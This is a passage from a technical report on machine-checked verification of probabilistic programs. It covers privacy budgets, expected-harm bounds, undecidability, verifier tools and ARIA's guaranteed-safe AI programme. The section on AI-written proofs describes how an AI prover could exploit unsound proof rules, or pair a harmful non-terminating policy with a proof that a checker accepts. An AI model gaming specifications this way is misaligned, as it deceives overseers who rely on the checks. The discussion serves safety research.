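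Amazon Web Services uses SampCert's samplers in its differential privacy products. It had not deployed SampCert's verified queries when the paper appeared, because its own query code is part of a highly optimised database and is much harder to replace than a sampler. In production, the proof therefore covers the shape of the noise but not whether the surrounding code adds enough of it or adds it to the right number.

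Even the samplers rely on some trusted code. When Lean compiles them directly, 57 lines of C++ connect them to the operating system's source of random bytes. Amazon's version is instead translated into the language Dafny and then into Python. The proofs also don't cover timing, so an attacker might still learn something from how long a draw takes.

### A budget the proof can split and spend

Most privacy libraries in practical use, such as OpenDP and Google's, track the privacy budget while the program runs. An analyst can choose each question after seeing the previous answers, and the library subtracts each answer's privacy loss from the budget. Haselwarter and colleagues designed the logic Clutch-DP (PLDI 2026) to verify such libraries. No earlier system could express and prove the correctness of this budget-tracking code.

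Clutch-DP is a separation logic, a kind of program logic in which an assertion describes one part of the computer's memory. A proof about code that uses only that part stays valid whatever the rest of the program does elsewhere. Clutch-DP treats the privacy budget in the same way, as a supply of credits:

- A proof can split ε₁ + ε₂ credits into ε₁ credits and ε₂ credits, and join them again.
- A proof can spend credits on a Laplace draw, at the same price as in apRHL, and then treat the noisy answers as equal.
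- A function is ε-private if two runs on adjacent databases, starting with ε credits, return equal results.

There are separate credits for δ, and one full δ credit is enough to prove anything, since every program is (ε, 1)-private.

apRHL attaches the privacy budget to a whole judgment. A Clutch-DP proof can instead put privacy credits in an invariant, store them with a data structure, or pass them to a function that someone else will write later.

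Clutch-DP can also return credits. For Above Threshold, the coupling proof described earlier fixes one output in advance and uses budget only in the week that produces it. Clutch-DP replaces this with a rule for a single comparison. A "yes", meaning that the noisy count reaches the noisy level, uses up the credits, and a "no" returns them. An analyst can therefore choose each question after seeing the previous answer. Haselwarter and colleagues verify the sparse vector technique in this interactive form, using only the specification of Above Threshold, not its code.

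### The privacy filter and the query cache

A privacy filter is a gatekeeper for the budget. It stores the remaining budget in a variable, here called left, and runs an analysis f only if left covers its cost:

```
try_run(cost, f):
  if (left < cost) {return none}
  else {left := left − cost; return f()}
```

The proof needs one invariant: `left` has the same value in both runs, and the filter holds exactly that many credits. Both runs therefore accept `f` or both refuse it, so a refusal reveals nothing about the data. If the filter accepts, the proof transfers `cost` credits from the filter to `f`. Whoever wrote `f` must show that it is private with a budget of `cost`, but doesn't need to know how much the rest of the program has used.

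Haselwarter and colleagues use the filter to verify an analysis that counts how many people meet each of a list of conditions. The analysis makes a rough count first, which uses little of the privacy budget, and makes a precise count only if the rough one is above a threshold. Suppose there are 100 conditions, and each rough count uses 0.01 of the budget and each precise count uses 0.1. Without the filter, the analyst has to budget for 100 precise counts as well as the rough ones, for a total of 100 · 0.11 = 11. If only five rough counts are above the threshold, the analysis uses 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. With the filter, the analyst can set the budget at 1.5. If more conditions turn out to be common, some counts will be missing from the results, but the privacy guarantee still holds.

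The query cache also saves budget, by storing each noisy answer and returning the same one if the question is repeated. The proof counts the first answer against the budget and can then treat the caches as equal in both runs, so later lookups use no budget. If 100 questions use 0.1 each but only 10 are distinct, the total is 1 instead of 10. Adding fresh noise to every repeat would have to use more budget, because an analyst could average the answers and cancel out much of the noise.

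The cache reuses noise safely because the noisy answer is already public. The faulty sparse vector variant also reused noise, but it published a number that the program had compared with the secret noisy level.

### What Rocq has checked

Haselwarter and colleagues proved the rules of Clutch-DP and all their case studies in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. Besides the filter, the cache and the sparse vector technique, the case studies include Report Noisy Max and a program that computes a private average. Choosing the noise for the average is tricky because the right amount depends on the largest value in the data, which is itself private. The program uses Above Threshold to find a suitable cap on the values, then adds noise to the capped sum and the count. Each of these three steps uses ε of the privacy budget, for a total of 3ε.

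Several things stay outside the proof:

- **Termination.** Clutch-DP guarantees privacy for the values a program returns. If someone can observe that a program never stops, a separate proof of termination is necessary.
- **The sampler.** Clutch-DP's programming language has Laplace noise built in, so the proof assumes that the draws are correct. SampCert proves this for its own samplers, and Haselwarter and colleagues would like to combine the two kinds of proof.
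- **The library's actual code.** The verified programs are models of OpenDP-style code in a small research language, whereas OpenDP itself is in Python and Rust.
- **Other privacy arguments.** Clutch-DP has no rules for Gaussian noise, for the extra privacy that comes from random sampling, or for the "advanced composition" theorem, which gives tighter totals over many queries. An extension of apRHL does cover advanced composition, and eRHL can prove the sampling result.
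- **Concurrency.** The programs run on one thread.

### Credits for errors and costs

Several related logics use credits for quantities other than privacy. In Eris (2024), a proof that starts with ε error credits shows that the program violates its specification with probability at most ε. Coneris (2025) extends this to programs with several threads, where the bound must hold for every order in which the threads might run. Tachis (2024) uses cost credits to bound an expected total cost, such as running time. Haselwarter and colleagues recommend logics in this family for the termination proofs that Clutch-DP leaves out.

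These logics are useful for expected harm because of their rule for random draws. A proof can assign different amounts of credit to different outcomes, as long as the average doesn't exceed the credit it had before the draw. Suppose a program fails if a die lands on 6. An Eris proof starts with 1/6 of a credit, then assigns a full credit to the 6 and none to the other results. Anything can be proved from a full error credit, so the 6 needs no further argument.

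If we read "cost" as "harm", the cost credits of Tachis become a harm budget. Suppose a step has outcomes with probabilities pᵢ and harms hᵢ. A proof that has c credits before the step can continue with cᵢ credits after outcome i if

$$\sum_i p_i\,(h_i + c_i) \;\le\; c.$$

Take a warehouse robot with a harm budget of 0.5 and three actions to perform:

1. It drives carefully to a shelf and does 4 units of harm with probability 1/20. This uses 0.2 credits and leaves 0.3, whether or not there is a collision.
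2. It scans the shelf, which is harmless, and finds fragile goods with probability 1/4. The proof assigns 0.6 credits to the fragile case and 0.2 to the other, since 1/4 · 0.6 + 3/4 · 0.2 = 0.3.
3. It restocks the shelf, with expected harm 0.6 if the goods are fragile and 0.2 if not. Either way, the credits are just enough.

The expected harm of the whole job is therefore at most 0.5. If the proof had to reserve enough for the worse case at every step, it would need 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. Clutch-DP's privacy credits follow this stricter rule, so where a draw leads to two cases, the proof must have enough credit for the one that needs more. Haselwarter and colleagues leave open whether an averaging rule is possible for their logic in full generality.

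A harm filter could use the same code as the privacy filter, subtracting the expected harm of each action from the budget. After the drive, `left` is 0.3, so the filter allows the restocking if the goods are sturdy and refuses it if they are fragile. Expected harm falls to 0.2 + 3/4 · 0.2 = 0.35, but a quarter of the shelves stay empty. The filter refuses fragile goods because it uses only the scan result that occurred, whereas the proof above could average over both.

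The inequality does not allow the filter to refund 0.2 after every drive without a collision, because the collision alone contributes 1/20 · 4 = 0.2 and leaves nothing to refund. With refunds, a robot with a budget of 0.5 could keep driving until its second collision, for a total harm of 8. Above Threshold can give refunds because a different coupling, which uses no budget, covers the answers below the level.

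The harm filter is correct for any sequence of actions, even one the robot chooses as it goes, because the harm so far plus the remaining budget never increases on average. But the harm declared for each action has to be an upper bound on its expected harm in every situation where the robot might take it.

### Finding proofs automatically

SampCert and Clutch-DP both rely on people to write the proofs. Tools that find privacy proofs automatically work for smaller classes of programs.

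Type systems are the most automatic approach. They check privacy much as a compiler checks that a program doesn't add a number to a word. Most of them can't handle variables that change during the run, and they prove only what follows from adding up privacy losses. LightDP (2017) goes further by using types to record how far a random draw in one run has to shift to match the draw in the other. It can verify the sparse vector technique, but the user has to supply the loop invariants.

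A product program combines two runs into a single program that an ordinary verifier can check. *Proving differential privacy in Hoare logic* replaces each pair of random draws with a nondeterministic choice and adds up the privacy loss in an extra variable. This method, too, can only add losses together, so it can't verify Report Noisy Max or the sparse vector technique.

Albarghouthi and Hsu were the first to prove both fully automatically. Their tool treats the proof as a game. For each random draw, it picks a coupling and adds that coupling's privacy loss to a total, and it wins if the outputs match and the total stays within ε. The coupling can use the same noise in both runs, shift one result by a fixed amount, or choose between these depending on the value drawn. The tool first looks for a winning strategy for a few rounds of the program's loop, then tries to prove that the strategy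 works for any number of rounds. If that fails, it tries again with more rounds.

The tool verified all nine algorithms in its test set. The quickest proof took about 7 seconds, and the slowest, for a sparse vector variant that publishes N noisy answers, took about 23 minutes. The programs use whole numbers and arrays, with Laplace or exponential noise, and the tool handles only pure differential privacy (δ = 0). Supporting a nonzero δ would be difficult because the method proves the guarantee separately for each possible output, so the values of δ would add up over all outputs and could make the guarantee useless.

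Gaussian noise always needs a positive δ, so it requires a different approach. The tool DiPApprox, presented in *Approximate Algorithms for Verifying Differential Privacy with Gaussian Distributions* (Bhusal, Chadha and colleagues, 2025), calculates the probability of each output to any desired precision and compares the results. For a given pair of inputs, it only has to check the worst set of outputs, which contains every output that is more than e^ε times as likely under one input as under the other. With 26 possible outputs, that means checking one set instead of about 67 million.

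DiPApprox returns "private", "not private" or "unknown". Bhusal and colleagues prove that, with enough precision, it will return one of the first two for all but finitely many values of δ. The programs must have finitely many possible inputs and outputs, and any loops must have a fixed number of rounds that can be written out in full. The tool could check a Gaussian sparse vector program with up to 25 queries within a 10-minute limit, but only for one pair of inputs. Checking all pairs soon exhausts the memory, because the number of inputs doubles with each extra query. For Gaussian versions of Report Noisy Max, the tests went up to five queries.

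Proofs written by hand can cover more general uses of Gaussian noise. Sato (2026), in *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL*, verifies a privacy bound for stochastic gradient descent with Gaussian noise, a standard method for training machine learning models on private data. The bound, which Sato calls rough, applies to a mathematical model of training that uses exact real numbers.

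### Proving that a program is not private

If a tool fails to find a proof, the program may still be private. To show that it isn't, one needs a counterexample, and Chatterjee, Goharshady and Źikelić (2026), in *SuperDP*, search for one in terms of expected values. Their tool looks for two adjacent inputs and a non-negative function f of the output such that

$$\mathbb{E}_1(f) \;>\; e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\mathbb{E}_2(f).$$

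They prove that such an f exists exactly when the program is not ε-private. In this report's terms, f is a harm function whose expected value differs by more than ε-privacy allows.

For randomised response, f can be the square of the answer, whose expected value is three times as high for a true yes as for a true no, which rules out every ε below log 3. For a single number with Laplace noise of parameter 1, SuperDP found the less obvious function 2q² + 393.92q⁴, where q is the noisy answer. With true answers of 2.5 and 1.5, its expected values are 54,402.08 and 22,092.64. Their ratio of about 2.46 rules out every ε below 0.90, and the true limit is 1.

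SuperDP proves a lower bound on one expected value and an upper bound on the other, so it doesn't need the exact values. It proves these bounds using conditions like those for loop invariants, and searches for the inputs, f and both bounds at the same time. It accepts programs with polynomial arithmetic and either discrete or continuous noise.

Chatterjee and colleagues compared SuperDP with two older tools on 15 programs, with a limit of 5 minutes each. CheckDP, a successor of LightDP, can both prove and refute privacy by analysing the program text. StatDP runs the program many times and applies a statistical test. In the table, a refutation is "tight" if the ε it rules out is within 0.1 of the true ε or, for programs that are not private for any ε, is at least 15.

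| Tool | Tight refutations | Weaker or none | Wrong | Time for tight refutations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperDP | 13 | 2 | 0 | 0.1 to 131 seconds |
| CheckDP | 7 | 6 | 2 | 0.4 to 60 seconds |
| StatDP | 5 | 9 | 1 | 2 to 52 seconds |

SuperDP ran out of time on Report Noisy Max and the sparse vector technique, which both older tools refuted tightly. These programs branch on comparisons between noisy numbers, and polynomials describe the probabilities of such branches poorly. CheckDP cannot express four of the programs because its syntax allows only Laplace noise. Its only wrong results were on two versions of randomised response, where it reported violations at levels of ε for which the method is private. Chatterjee and colleagues attribute these errors to a bug in how CheckDP validates its counterexamples. They had to imitate the coin flips with Laplace noise to run these two programs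 in CheckDP.

One test program always returns 0 on one input, but on another it returns 1 with probability at most one in a million. It is not private for any ε, because a 1 reveals the input. StatDP found no violation, since a test based on sampling would need a very large number of runs to produce a 1. SuperDP refuted the program's privacy in 0.1 seconds.

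## How far the proofs can be automated

Albarghouthi and Hsu's tool and SuperDP search for whole proofs, but only for narrow classes of programs. For expected harm in general, the work splits into three tasks. A computer can always compute the pre-expectation of code without loops, and it can usually check a proposed invariant. The third task, finding an invariant, is the hardest to automate, and mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can do it for every program.

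### What is mechanical

For a program without loops, calculating wp takes only substitution, addition, multiplication and maxima, so a computer can do it by working through the program text from bottom to top. Batz and colleagues show that a computer can also extract the best policy from loop-free code without help.

For programs with loops, the user must supply an invariant, but the rest of the method stays mechanical. In one of the paper's examples, two players take turns removing one, two or three tokens from a table, and whoever takes the last token loses. Player 1 moves at random. The user supplies an invariant that guarantees player 2 a winning probability of at least 2/3, and the method then rules out every move that could break the guarantee. The remaining moves form the well-known winning strategy of leaving a number of tokens one greater than a multiple of 4 whenever possible.

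Checking an invariant I means computing Φ(I) in one pass through the loop body and then deciding whether Φ(I) ≤ I in every state. The pass is mechanical if the body has no nested loops. The difficulty of deciding the inequality depends on the arithmetic involved.

### What no algorithm can decide

*On the hardness of analyzing probabilistic programs* (Kaminski, Katoen and Matheja, 2018) determines exactly how hard it is to bound an expected value for programs without nondeterministic choice. It uses the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks a question by the pattern of "there is" and "for all" quantifiers needed to reduce it to facts a computer can check.

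| Question, for one starting state | Pattern | As hard as asking whether an ordinary program |
|---|---|---|
| Is the expected value above q? | there is (Σ⁰₁) | halts on a given input |
| Is it below q? | there is, for all (Σ⁰₂) | runs forever on some input |
| Is it exactly q? | for all, there is (Π⁰₂) | halts on every input |
| Does the program stop with probability 1? | for all, there is (Π⁰₂) | halts on every input |
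| Is its expected running time finite? | there is, for all (Σ⁰₂) | runs forever on some input |

The restart loop has an expected harm of 0.5. Five rounds of applying Φ, starting from 0, give 0.4864, which confirms that the expected harm is above 0.48. Whenever the expected harm is above q, some round gives a value above q, so a computer that runs long enough can confirm every true statement of this kind. No round confirms that the expected harm is below 0.51, because later rounds might add more. That upper bound holds exactly when there is a margin δ > 0 such that the value stays below 0.51 − δ in every round, and there are infinitely many rounds to check.

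Kaminski and Katoen (2015), in *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination*, show with a very short program that even lower bounds are undecidable. Let Q be any ordinary program with a fixed input:

```
v := 0;
{v := 1} [1/2] {run Q; v := 1}
```

The expected value of v is 1 if Q halts and 1/2 if it doesn't. An algorithm that could always decide whether this value is above 1/2 would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

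Their program for upper bounds draws two random numbers, i with probability 1/2ⁱ⁺¹ and k with probability 1/2ᵏ⁺¹. It then runs Q on its i-th possible input, and sets v to 2ᵏ⁺¹ if Q halts after exactly k steps and to 0 otherwise. The value 2ᵏ⁺¹ cancels the 1/2ᵏ⁺¹ chance of drawing the right k, so each input on which Q halts contributes 1/2ⁱ⁺¹ to the expected value of v. These contributions add up to 1 if Q halts on every input, and to less than 1 if it runs forever on at least one. To confirm that the expected value is below 1, an algorithm would therefore have to confirm that Q runs forever on some input, and no algorithm can do this for every such Q.

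A safety requirement usually has the form "at most b" rather than "below b". "At most 0.5" is false exactly when the expected harm is above 0.5, and a computer will detect that after enough rounds. It can therefore refute every false bound of this form, but it cannot confirm every true one.

Whether an expected value is finite is also undecidable, and checking each part of a program separately doesn't settle it for the whole. Kaminski and colleagues give an example with two loops. One flips a fair coin until it comes up heads, doubling x after each flip, and the other counts x down to 0. Each loop takes a finite number of steps on average from every starting state. Run in sequence, they take an infinite number of steps on average, because x doubles with each flip while the probability of reaching that value halves. If each step of the countdown did 1 unit of harm, the expected harm would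 be infinite.

Bounds on variance are even harder to verify. Kaminski and colleagues prove that lower bounds on variance are as hard to verify as upper bounds, so unrolling loops is not enough to confirm either.

### Why upper bounds are easier to prove

Running a program for longer gives better lower bounds on expected harm, but never an upper bound. Given an invariant, however, an upper bound is easier to prove than a lower bound, because Park induction replaces infinitely many rounds with a single inequality, Φ(I) ≤ I. Proving a lower bound from an invariant requires extra conditions, such as those of Hark and colleagues. Unrolling the loop avoids these conditions but only proves bounds below the true value, so no finite number of rounds proves that the expected harm of the restart loop is at least 0.5.

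A computer cannot confirm every true upper bound by trying every possible invariant in turn, because no algorithm can decide every inequality Φ(I) ≤ I in a notation rich enough to express the invariants needed. A suitable invariant always exists, since the exact expected harm is itself an invariant, and the completeness theorem of 2020 guarantees that a fixed notation can express it. If an algorithm could decide every such inequality, the search would eventually confirm every true upper bound, which the undecidability results rule out. Tools therefore either restrict the arithmetic or sometimes fail to give an answer.

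### From an inequality to a solver query

The verifier Caesar may return no answer. Schröer, Batz and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Caesar*, after five years of development. The user writes the program, the post-expectation and the bound to prove, and annotates each loop with a proof rule, such as Park induction with a particular invariant. The keyword `coproc` marks an upper bound and `proc` a lower bound.

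Caesar computes the pre-expectations and turns each required inequality into a search for a counterexample. It passes this search to Z3, an SMT solver, which looks for values that make a formula true or shows that there are none. For the restart loop with the invariant h + 0.5 · [done = 0], the query for unfinished states amounts to this: is there an h ≥ 0 with

$$0.8\cdot h + 0.2\cdot(h+2+0.5) \;>\; h+0.5\;?$$

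The two sides are equal, so no such h exists and the invariant passes. With 0.4 in place of 0.5, the left side is larger, and Z3 can return h = 0 as a counterexample. The third possible outcome is "unknown". Expectations can be infinite, but ordinary arithmetic in Z3 has no infinite values, so Caesar represents each value as a number and a flag that marks infinity.

A counterexample to an invariant doesn't show the bound is false, because the invariant may be too loose in some other state. To refute an upper bound, the user has to pick a rule that can only underestimate expected harm, such as unrolling the loop a fixed number of times. Caesar keeps track of which rules overestimate and which underestimate, and warns when a combination proves nothing, as it would for the reversed form of Park induction.

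One of Schröer and colleagues' examples is a protocol that sends packets over an unreliable channel. Each attempt fails with probability 0.01, and the sender gives up if one packet fails m times in a row. For n packets, the bound on the probability of giving up is

$$1-(1-0.01^m)^n.$$

For 1,000 packets, this is about 0.095 with two attempts per packet and about 0.001 with three. Caesar can prove the formula for every m and n at once, which testing could not do.

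For programs and expectations with only linear arithmetic, checking an invariant is decidable and, in practice, fast. *A Deductive Verification Infrastructure for Probabilistic Programs (Extended Version)* reports an average of 0.2 seconds per program and a maximum of 2.3 seconds, on benchmarks that include communication protocols and loops of unlimited length. These times don't include the work of finding the invariants.

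### Letting the computer improve a guess

The simplest candidate for an invariant is the requirement itself. Consider the version of the restart loop that adds 2 units of harm at each failure, and suppose the requirement is that the harm still to come is at most 0.5 in every state. The constant 0.5 fails as an invariant because, while the restart is unfinished, one pass gives 0.8 · 0.5 + 0.2 · (2 + 0.5) = 0.9, which exceeds 0.5. The result is too high because the constant allows for 0.5 units of further harm even after the restart has succeeded, when there can be none.

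A method called k-induction repairs such guesses automatically. For a requirement Y, let

$$\Psi(Z) = \min(\Phi(Z),\,Y).$$

Applying Ψ to the constant 0.5 gives 0 for finished states and leaves 0.5 for unfinished ones. Another pass through the loop now gives 0.8 · 0 + 0.2 · 2.5 = 0.5, as required. Basgöze and colleagues have a similar example with a fair coin. In general,

$$\text{if } \Phi(\Psi^k(Y)) \le Y, \text{ then } \mathrm{wp}[\![\text{while}\,(\varphi)\,\{C\}]\!](f) \le Y.$$

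To see why, let Z be Ψᵏ(Y). Applying Ψ never raises the values in this sequence, so Z ≤ Y and Ψ(Z) ≤ Z. By the condition, Φ(Z) is at most Y, so taking the minimum changes nothing and Ψ(Z) = Φ(Z). Hence Φ(Z) ≤ Z, which makes Z an ordinary invariant. k-induction therefore constructs an invariant for Park induction from the requirement.

The method doesn't always succeed. For example, it fails for every k on the true but lopsided bound for the restart loop, which was 0.5 at h = 0 and h + 100 for every other h. At h = 0, successive passes give 20.4, 4.48, 1.296 and so on, which approach 0.5 without reaching it. If the bound at h = 0 were loosened slightly to 0.51, five applications of Ψ would be enough for an automatic proof.

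### Templates and data

Another approach fixes the shape of the invariant and leaves some numbers open. For the original restart loop, with h as the post-expectation, we could try the template h + c · [done = 0]. The condition for unfinished states is then

$$0.8\cdot h + 0.2\cdot(h+2+c) \;\le\; h + c,$$

which simplifies to 0.4 + 0.2c ≤ c, so any c of at least 0.5 works. With the template h + c, without the indicator, one pass gives h + c + 0.4, and no c works. Choosing a template is still a guess, but a much vaguer one than choosing an invariant. Joost-Pieter Katoen, Annabelle McIver and colleagues published a method for generating linear invariants in 2010.

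For larger templates, a tool can alternate between guessing and checking. It picks numbers that satisfy the condition in a few sample states, then uses a solver to look for a state where the condition fails. If the solver finds one, the tool adds it to the samples and guesses again. Here, the guess c = 0 fails at h = 0, and adding that state forces c to be at least 0.5, which passes the check.

The tool can also get its guesses from data, an approach that Jialu Bao and colleagues developed in 2022. It runs the program many times from different starting states and fits a formula to the average results. These runs can't prove an upper bound, so the formula is only a candidate invariant that must still be checked. For the restart loop, averages over 1,000 runs would typically be off by about 0.035. A fitted formula of h + 0.47 · [done = 0] fails the check, but h + 0.53 · [done = 0] passes, so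 it makes sense to round up for upper bounds.

### When the formulas explode

Checking is fast only while the formulas stay small. Every step of k-induction adds another copy of the loop body, and each conditional or coin flip can double the number of cases. Basgöze and colleagues illustrate this with a program that goes through an array A of N numbers:

```
i := 0;
while (i < N) {
  if (A[i] > 0) {{x := 0} [1/2] {skip}};
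  i := i + 1
}
```

The expected final value of x depends on which entries are positive. Verifiers such as Caesar in effect write this value as a list of cases, one for each combination, so N entries produce 2ᴺ cases, or over a million for 20 entries.

Most of the cases are duplicates. Each positive entry halves the expected value, so the result depends only on the number of positive entries, and there are only N + 1 different results. Basgöze and colleagues merge the duplicates with a decision diagram, a graph whose inner nodes are yes-or-no questions about the starting state and whose end nodes are formulas such as x/2. Sequences of answers that leave the same remaining function lead to the same node. For N = 2, "only A[0] is positive" and "only A[1] is positive" both end at x/2. If the diagram tests the entries in order, it has 210 question nodes and 21 end nodes for N = 20.

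Sharing doesn't remove contradictory combinations of answers. For example, if a and b are non-negative integers, a < 1 and b < 1 mean that both are 0, so a + 1 ≤ b can't be true. An SMT solver can detect paths with such contradictions and prune them from the diagram. One test program counts heads in a and tails in b, and conditions on heads never being ahead. With a limit of 40, its diagram has 1,923,612 nodes before pruning and 1,723 afterwards.

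In the experiments, this approach extended verification of a network protocol from 5 participants to 25, and of array routines from 5 entries to hundreds. The tool, DDSolve, also supports the maximising form of nondeterministic choice that harm bounds need. Adding nondeterministic choice barely changed how DDSolve compared with Caesar.

The results are more mixed outside these families. Caesar solved its own older benchmarks within 0.1 seconds, which is less than DDSolve takes to start. On eight other benchmarks, DDSolve was better on four and Caesar on two. Both of Caesar's wins were induction tasks on which a few pruning steps slowed DDSolve down massively. Pruning was essential for k-induction, but it often took slightly more time than it saved when the tool only unrolled a loop. DDSolve also did badly on a program that copies array entries one place to the right at random, because it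 couldn't prune the diagram. With nonlinear arithmetic, pruning was often too slow to be practical.

DDSolve solved over twenty additional benchmarks when it ran on four or more threads, and 24 threads often made it 5 to 16 times as fast. It clearly beat Storm, a leading tool for systems with finitely many states, on two families of grid programs. On a third family, however, DDSolve was slower with 24 threads than with 4.

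These gains reduce the computation needed for checking and unrolling, but they don't supply invariants. To use k-induction on nested loops, someone must still rewrite the loops by hand as a single loop. Unrolling alone can't prove the 0.5 bound for the restart loop, because the values never stop changing.

### Proofs written by AI

An invariant that passes the check proves its upper bound regardless of where it came from, so an AI model can propose it. Caesar averages 0.2 seconds per program, which allows about 18,000 attempts in an hour, so even a model that was right once in a thousand tries would be useful. Similarly, a badly chosen coupling gives a loose but valid bound on the difference between two policies. Lower bounds need more care because of their extra conditions.

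AI systems already help write machine-checked proofs about probabilistic programs, as they did for the Lean library VCVio. This shows the approach works in a real project, but it isn't a controlled measurement of how often the systems succeed or how much help they need.

A result from Caesar is only as reliable as Caesar's translation and Z3, both of which are large programs. Lean instead requires every proof to take the form of a proof term, a complete object that a comparatively small part of the system checks step by step. A proof that passes this check can be accepted even if the method used to find it is unreliable.

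*Iris in Lean* (De Medeiros, Soeser and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds Iris, a widely used framework for separation logics, in Lean and applies it to probabilistic programs. Part of the reason for the move was to gain access to Lean's mathematical library of nearly 2.5 million lines. The proof commands are programs that construct proof terms, which Lean then checks. For example, the command `isplit` divides the goal "A and B" into two goals and builds a term that proves the original from proofs of both. If a bug in the command produced a faulty term, Lean would reject it.

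The rules of the logic must also be proved sound, or an untrusted prover may find an error in them. A user's proof accidentally exploited the earlier bug in EasyCrypt's Laplace rule, and a search over thousands of attempts could exploit such an error repeatedly. In Iris, an "adequacy" theorem connects proofs in the logic to what programs do when they run.

None of this checks that the theorem is the right one. One example from de Medeiros and colleagues is a program that sorts a list and then tests whether the result is in order. Their final theorem is that, for every list, the program doesn't get stuck and returns "true" if it terminates. The theorem would also hold if the sorting routine always returned the empty list or ran forever. Their separate specification of the sorting routine rules out always returning the empty list, because it also requires the result to contain the same items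 as the input.

The corresponding loophole is worse for expected harm. Suppose an AI system writes both a policy and its proof, and the only test is whether a checker accepts "expected final harm is at most 0.5". A harmful policy that loops forever would pass. The proof would be correct, and only someone who read the specification would notice that it doesn't cover harm before the program stops.

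## From verified programs to AI systems acting in the world

A bound on a program's expected harm is a reason to let an AI system act only if one also accepts a longer argument:

1. A program can describe the part of the world that the system affects, and a function of the program's states can measure the harm. The system's policy belongs to this program, either as code or as unknown code behind a known interface.
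2. Someone can find a proof that the program's expected harm is at most b.
3. The number b is low enough to act on.

The logics guarantee only that a correct proof gives a true bound on the program. Everything else depends on physics, people and computing power.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it has a quantitative guarantee based on three components. A world model describes how the system's actions change its environment, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification relative to the model. In a program logic, the world model is the code around the system's policy, and the system can remain a black box. The specification is a harm function with a limit, and the verifier is a tool such as Caesar or Lean.

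They rank world models by how much safety each would give if it worked. The table's last column adds what a program logic could do with each.

| Level | World model | Use in a program logic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data | Nothing to reason about |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A program in principle, but far too large to analyse |
| 2 | Causal models from a machine-learned generator that people can test | Readable text of uncertain accuracy |
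| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Readable text that experts accept |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Readable text with a proven link to physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Nondeterministic choice over everything |

Dalrymple and colleagues consider probabilistic programs a promising way to write world models, and suggest that language models could write the programs. For specifications they mention probabilistic computation tree logic, which can express requirements like "with probability at least 0.99, the robot stays out of the ward until the alarm ends". They also require that a system can satisfy its specification completely, so that there is no reason for it to keep optimising. A limit on expected harm fits this requirement well. If the limit is 0.5, a policy with expected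 harm 0.4 already satisfies it, and there is no benefit in reducing the harm to 0.3.

### ARIA's programme and its change of course

The British funding agency ARIA has put £59 million into building tools for this kind of guarantee. In its *Safeguarded AI TA1.1 Theory Call for proposals* (2024), ARIA sought languages for world models, probabilistic specifications, neural controllers and proof certificates. Ammann keeps that aim in the programme's May 2026 thesis, where specifications are probabilistic temporal-logic claims and counterfactual queries, like the earlier bound relative to doing nothing.

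The thesis leaves the choice of logic open. Its goal is a common foundation on which many modelling languages can run, much as database software grew out of the relational model of 1970. The theory projects in Ammann's programme include quantitative predicate logic for verified machine learning, type systems for probabilistic programs, and supermartingale certificates for temporal logic. Weakest pre-expectations and relational logics like eRHL don't appear in any of the project titles. Supermartingale certificates are the closest to them, because they use the same mathematics as loop invariants.

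The programme has changed direction since 2024. The original plan set aside £18 million for a non-profit to develop AI that could use the tools. Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. Since general models would probably soon have the necessary skills, ARIA cancelled the plan and widened the toolkit instead.

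It then dropped the next phase of applications in physical systems. That phase was meant to show a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service, on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. ARIA now regards that hypothesis as falsified. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on such a "gatekeeper" has become less likely.

Ammann's programme is now starting with applications in cybersecurity, where it funds eight projects with £22 million. A further call invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, while the programme pays a separate team to attack the results. These projects will show whether AI can produce large proofs about real code. They will show much less about whether a program can describe a hospital ward, because a security proof mostly needs a model of a computer and an attacker.

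### Whether a program can describe the world

Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, where they know or control the operating environment. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that hand-written models may not work for systems that deal with people, economies or ecosystems. Even perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough, since whether a molecule is toxic, for instance, depends on facts about human cells that nobody can derive from physical laws alone.

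To model people, they suggest nondeterministic choice, so that the proof has to cover a set of possible behaviours. Suppose a robot passes ten people, and hitting someone does 100 units of harm. If each person steps into its path with probability 0.001 and the robot can't stop in time, the expected harm is 10 · 0.001 · 100 = 1. If nondeterministic choice decides who steps out, the worst case is that all ten do, and the harm is 1,000. A slower robot that can always stop has expected harm 0 in both models. So this approach works for designs that are safe whatever people do, but for most others it gives bounds too high to be useful.

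A more basic worry is that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. One of several replies from Dalrymple and colleagues is that an AI system can only be dangerous if it can plan reliably, which would mean that accurate models of the world are possible. But a proof needs a model that covers everything the agent might do, which is more than the agent needs to find one plan that works.

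Another reply is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, but they can still be wrong. The last reply is to build the uncertainty into the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

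For expected harm, this allowance can be larger than the bound itself. If harm never exceeds M, the real expected harm is at most

$$b + M\cdot\bigl(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\bigr).$$

With b = 0.5, M = 100, ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, this is about 10. To keep the allowance below 0.1, ε has to be about 1 in 100,000. Showing that with 95% confidence requires testing about 300,000 independent steps without an error. The allowance is smaller if the system can recover from wrong predictions. If one wrong prediction never raises the eventual harm by more than 1 unit, 100 steps add at most 100 · 0.001 · 1 = 0.1.

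The world model therefore still depends on testing and shares its weaknesses. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a self-driving car's test record may stop being valid if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars. An error rate measured before that change would also be out of date. For this reason, Ammann's thesis includes run-time monitoring to check whether new observations still fit the model.

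### Bounding harm when the true model is unknown

A proof in a program logic is about one given model, or a set of models that nondeterministic choice can describe. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* instead starts with many theories of the world and updates their plausibility as data arrive. Its simpler bound, described earlier, holds only when observations are independent and come from a fixed source. A second bound does not require this, which matters because an agent's actions change what it observes.

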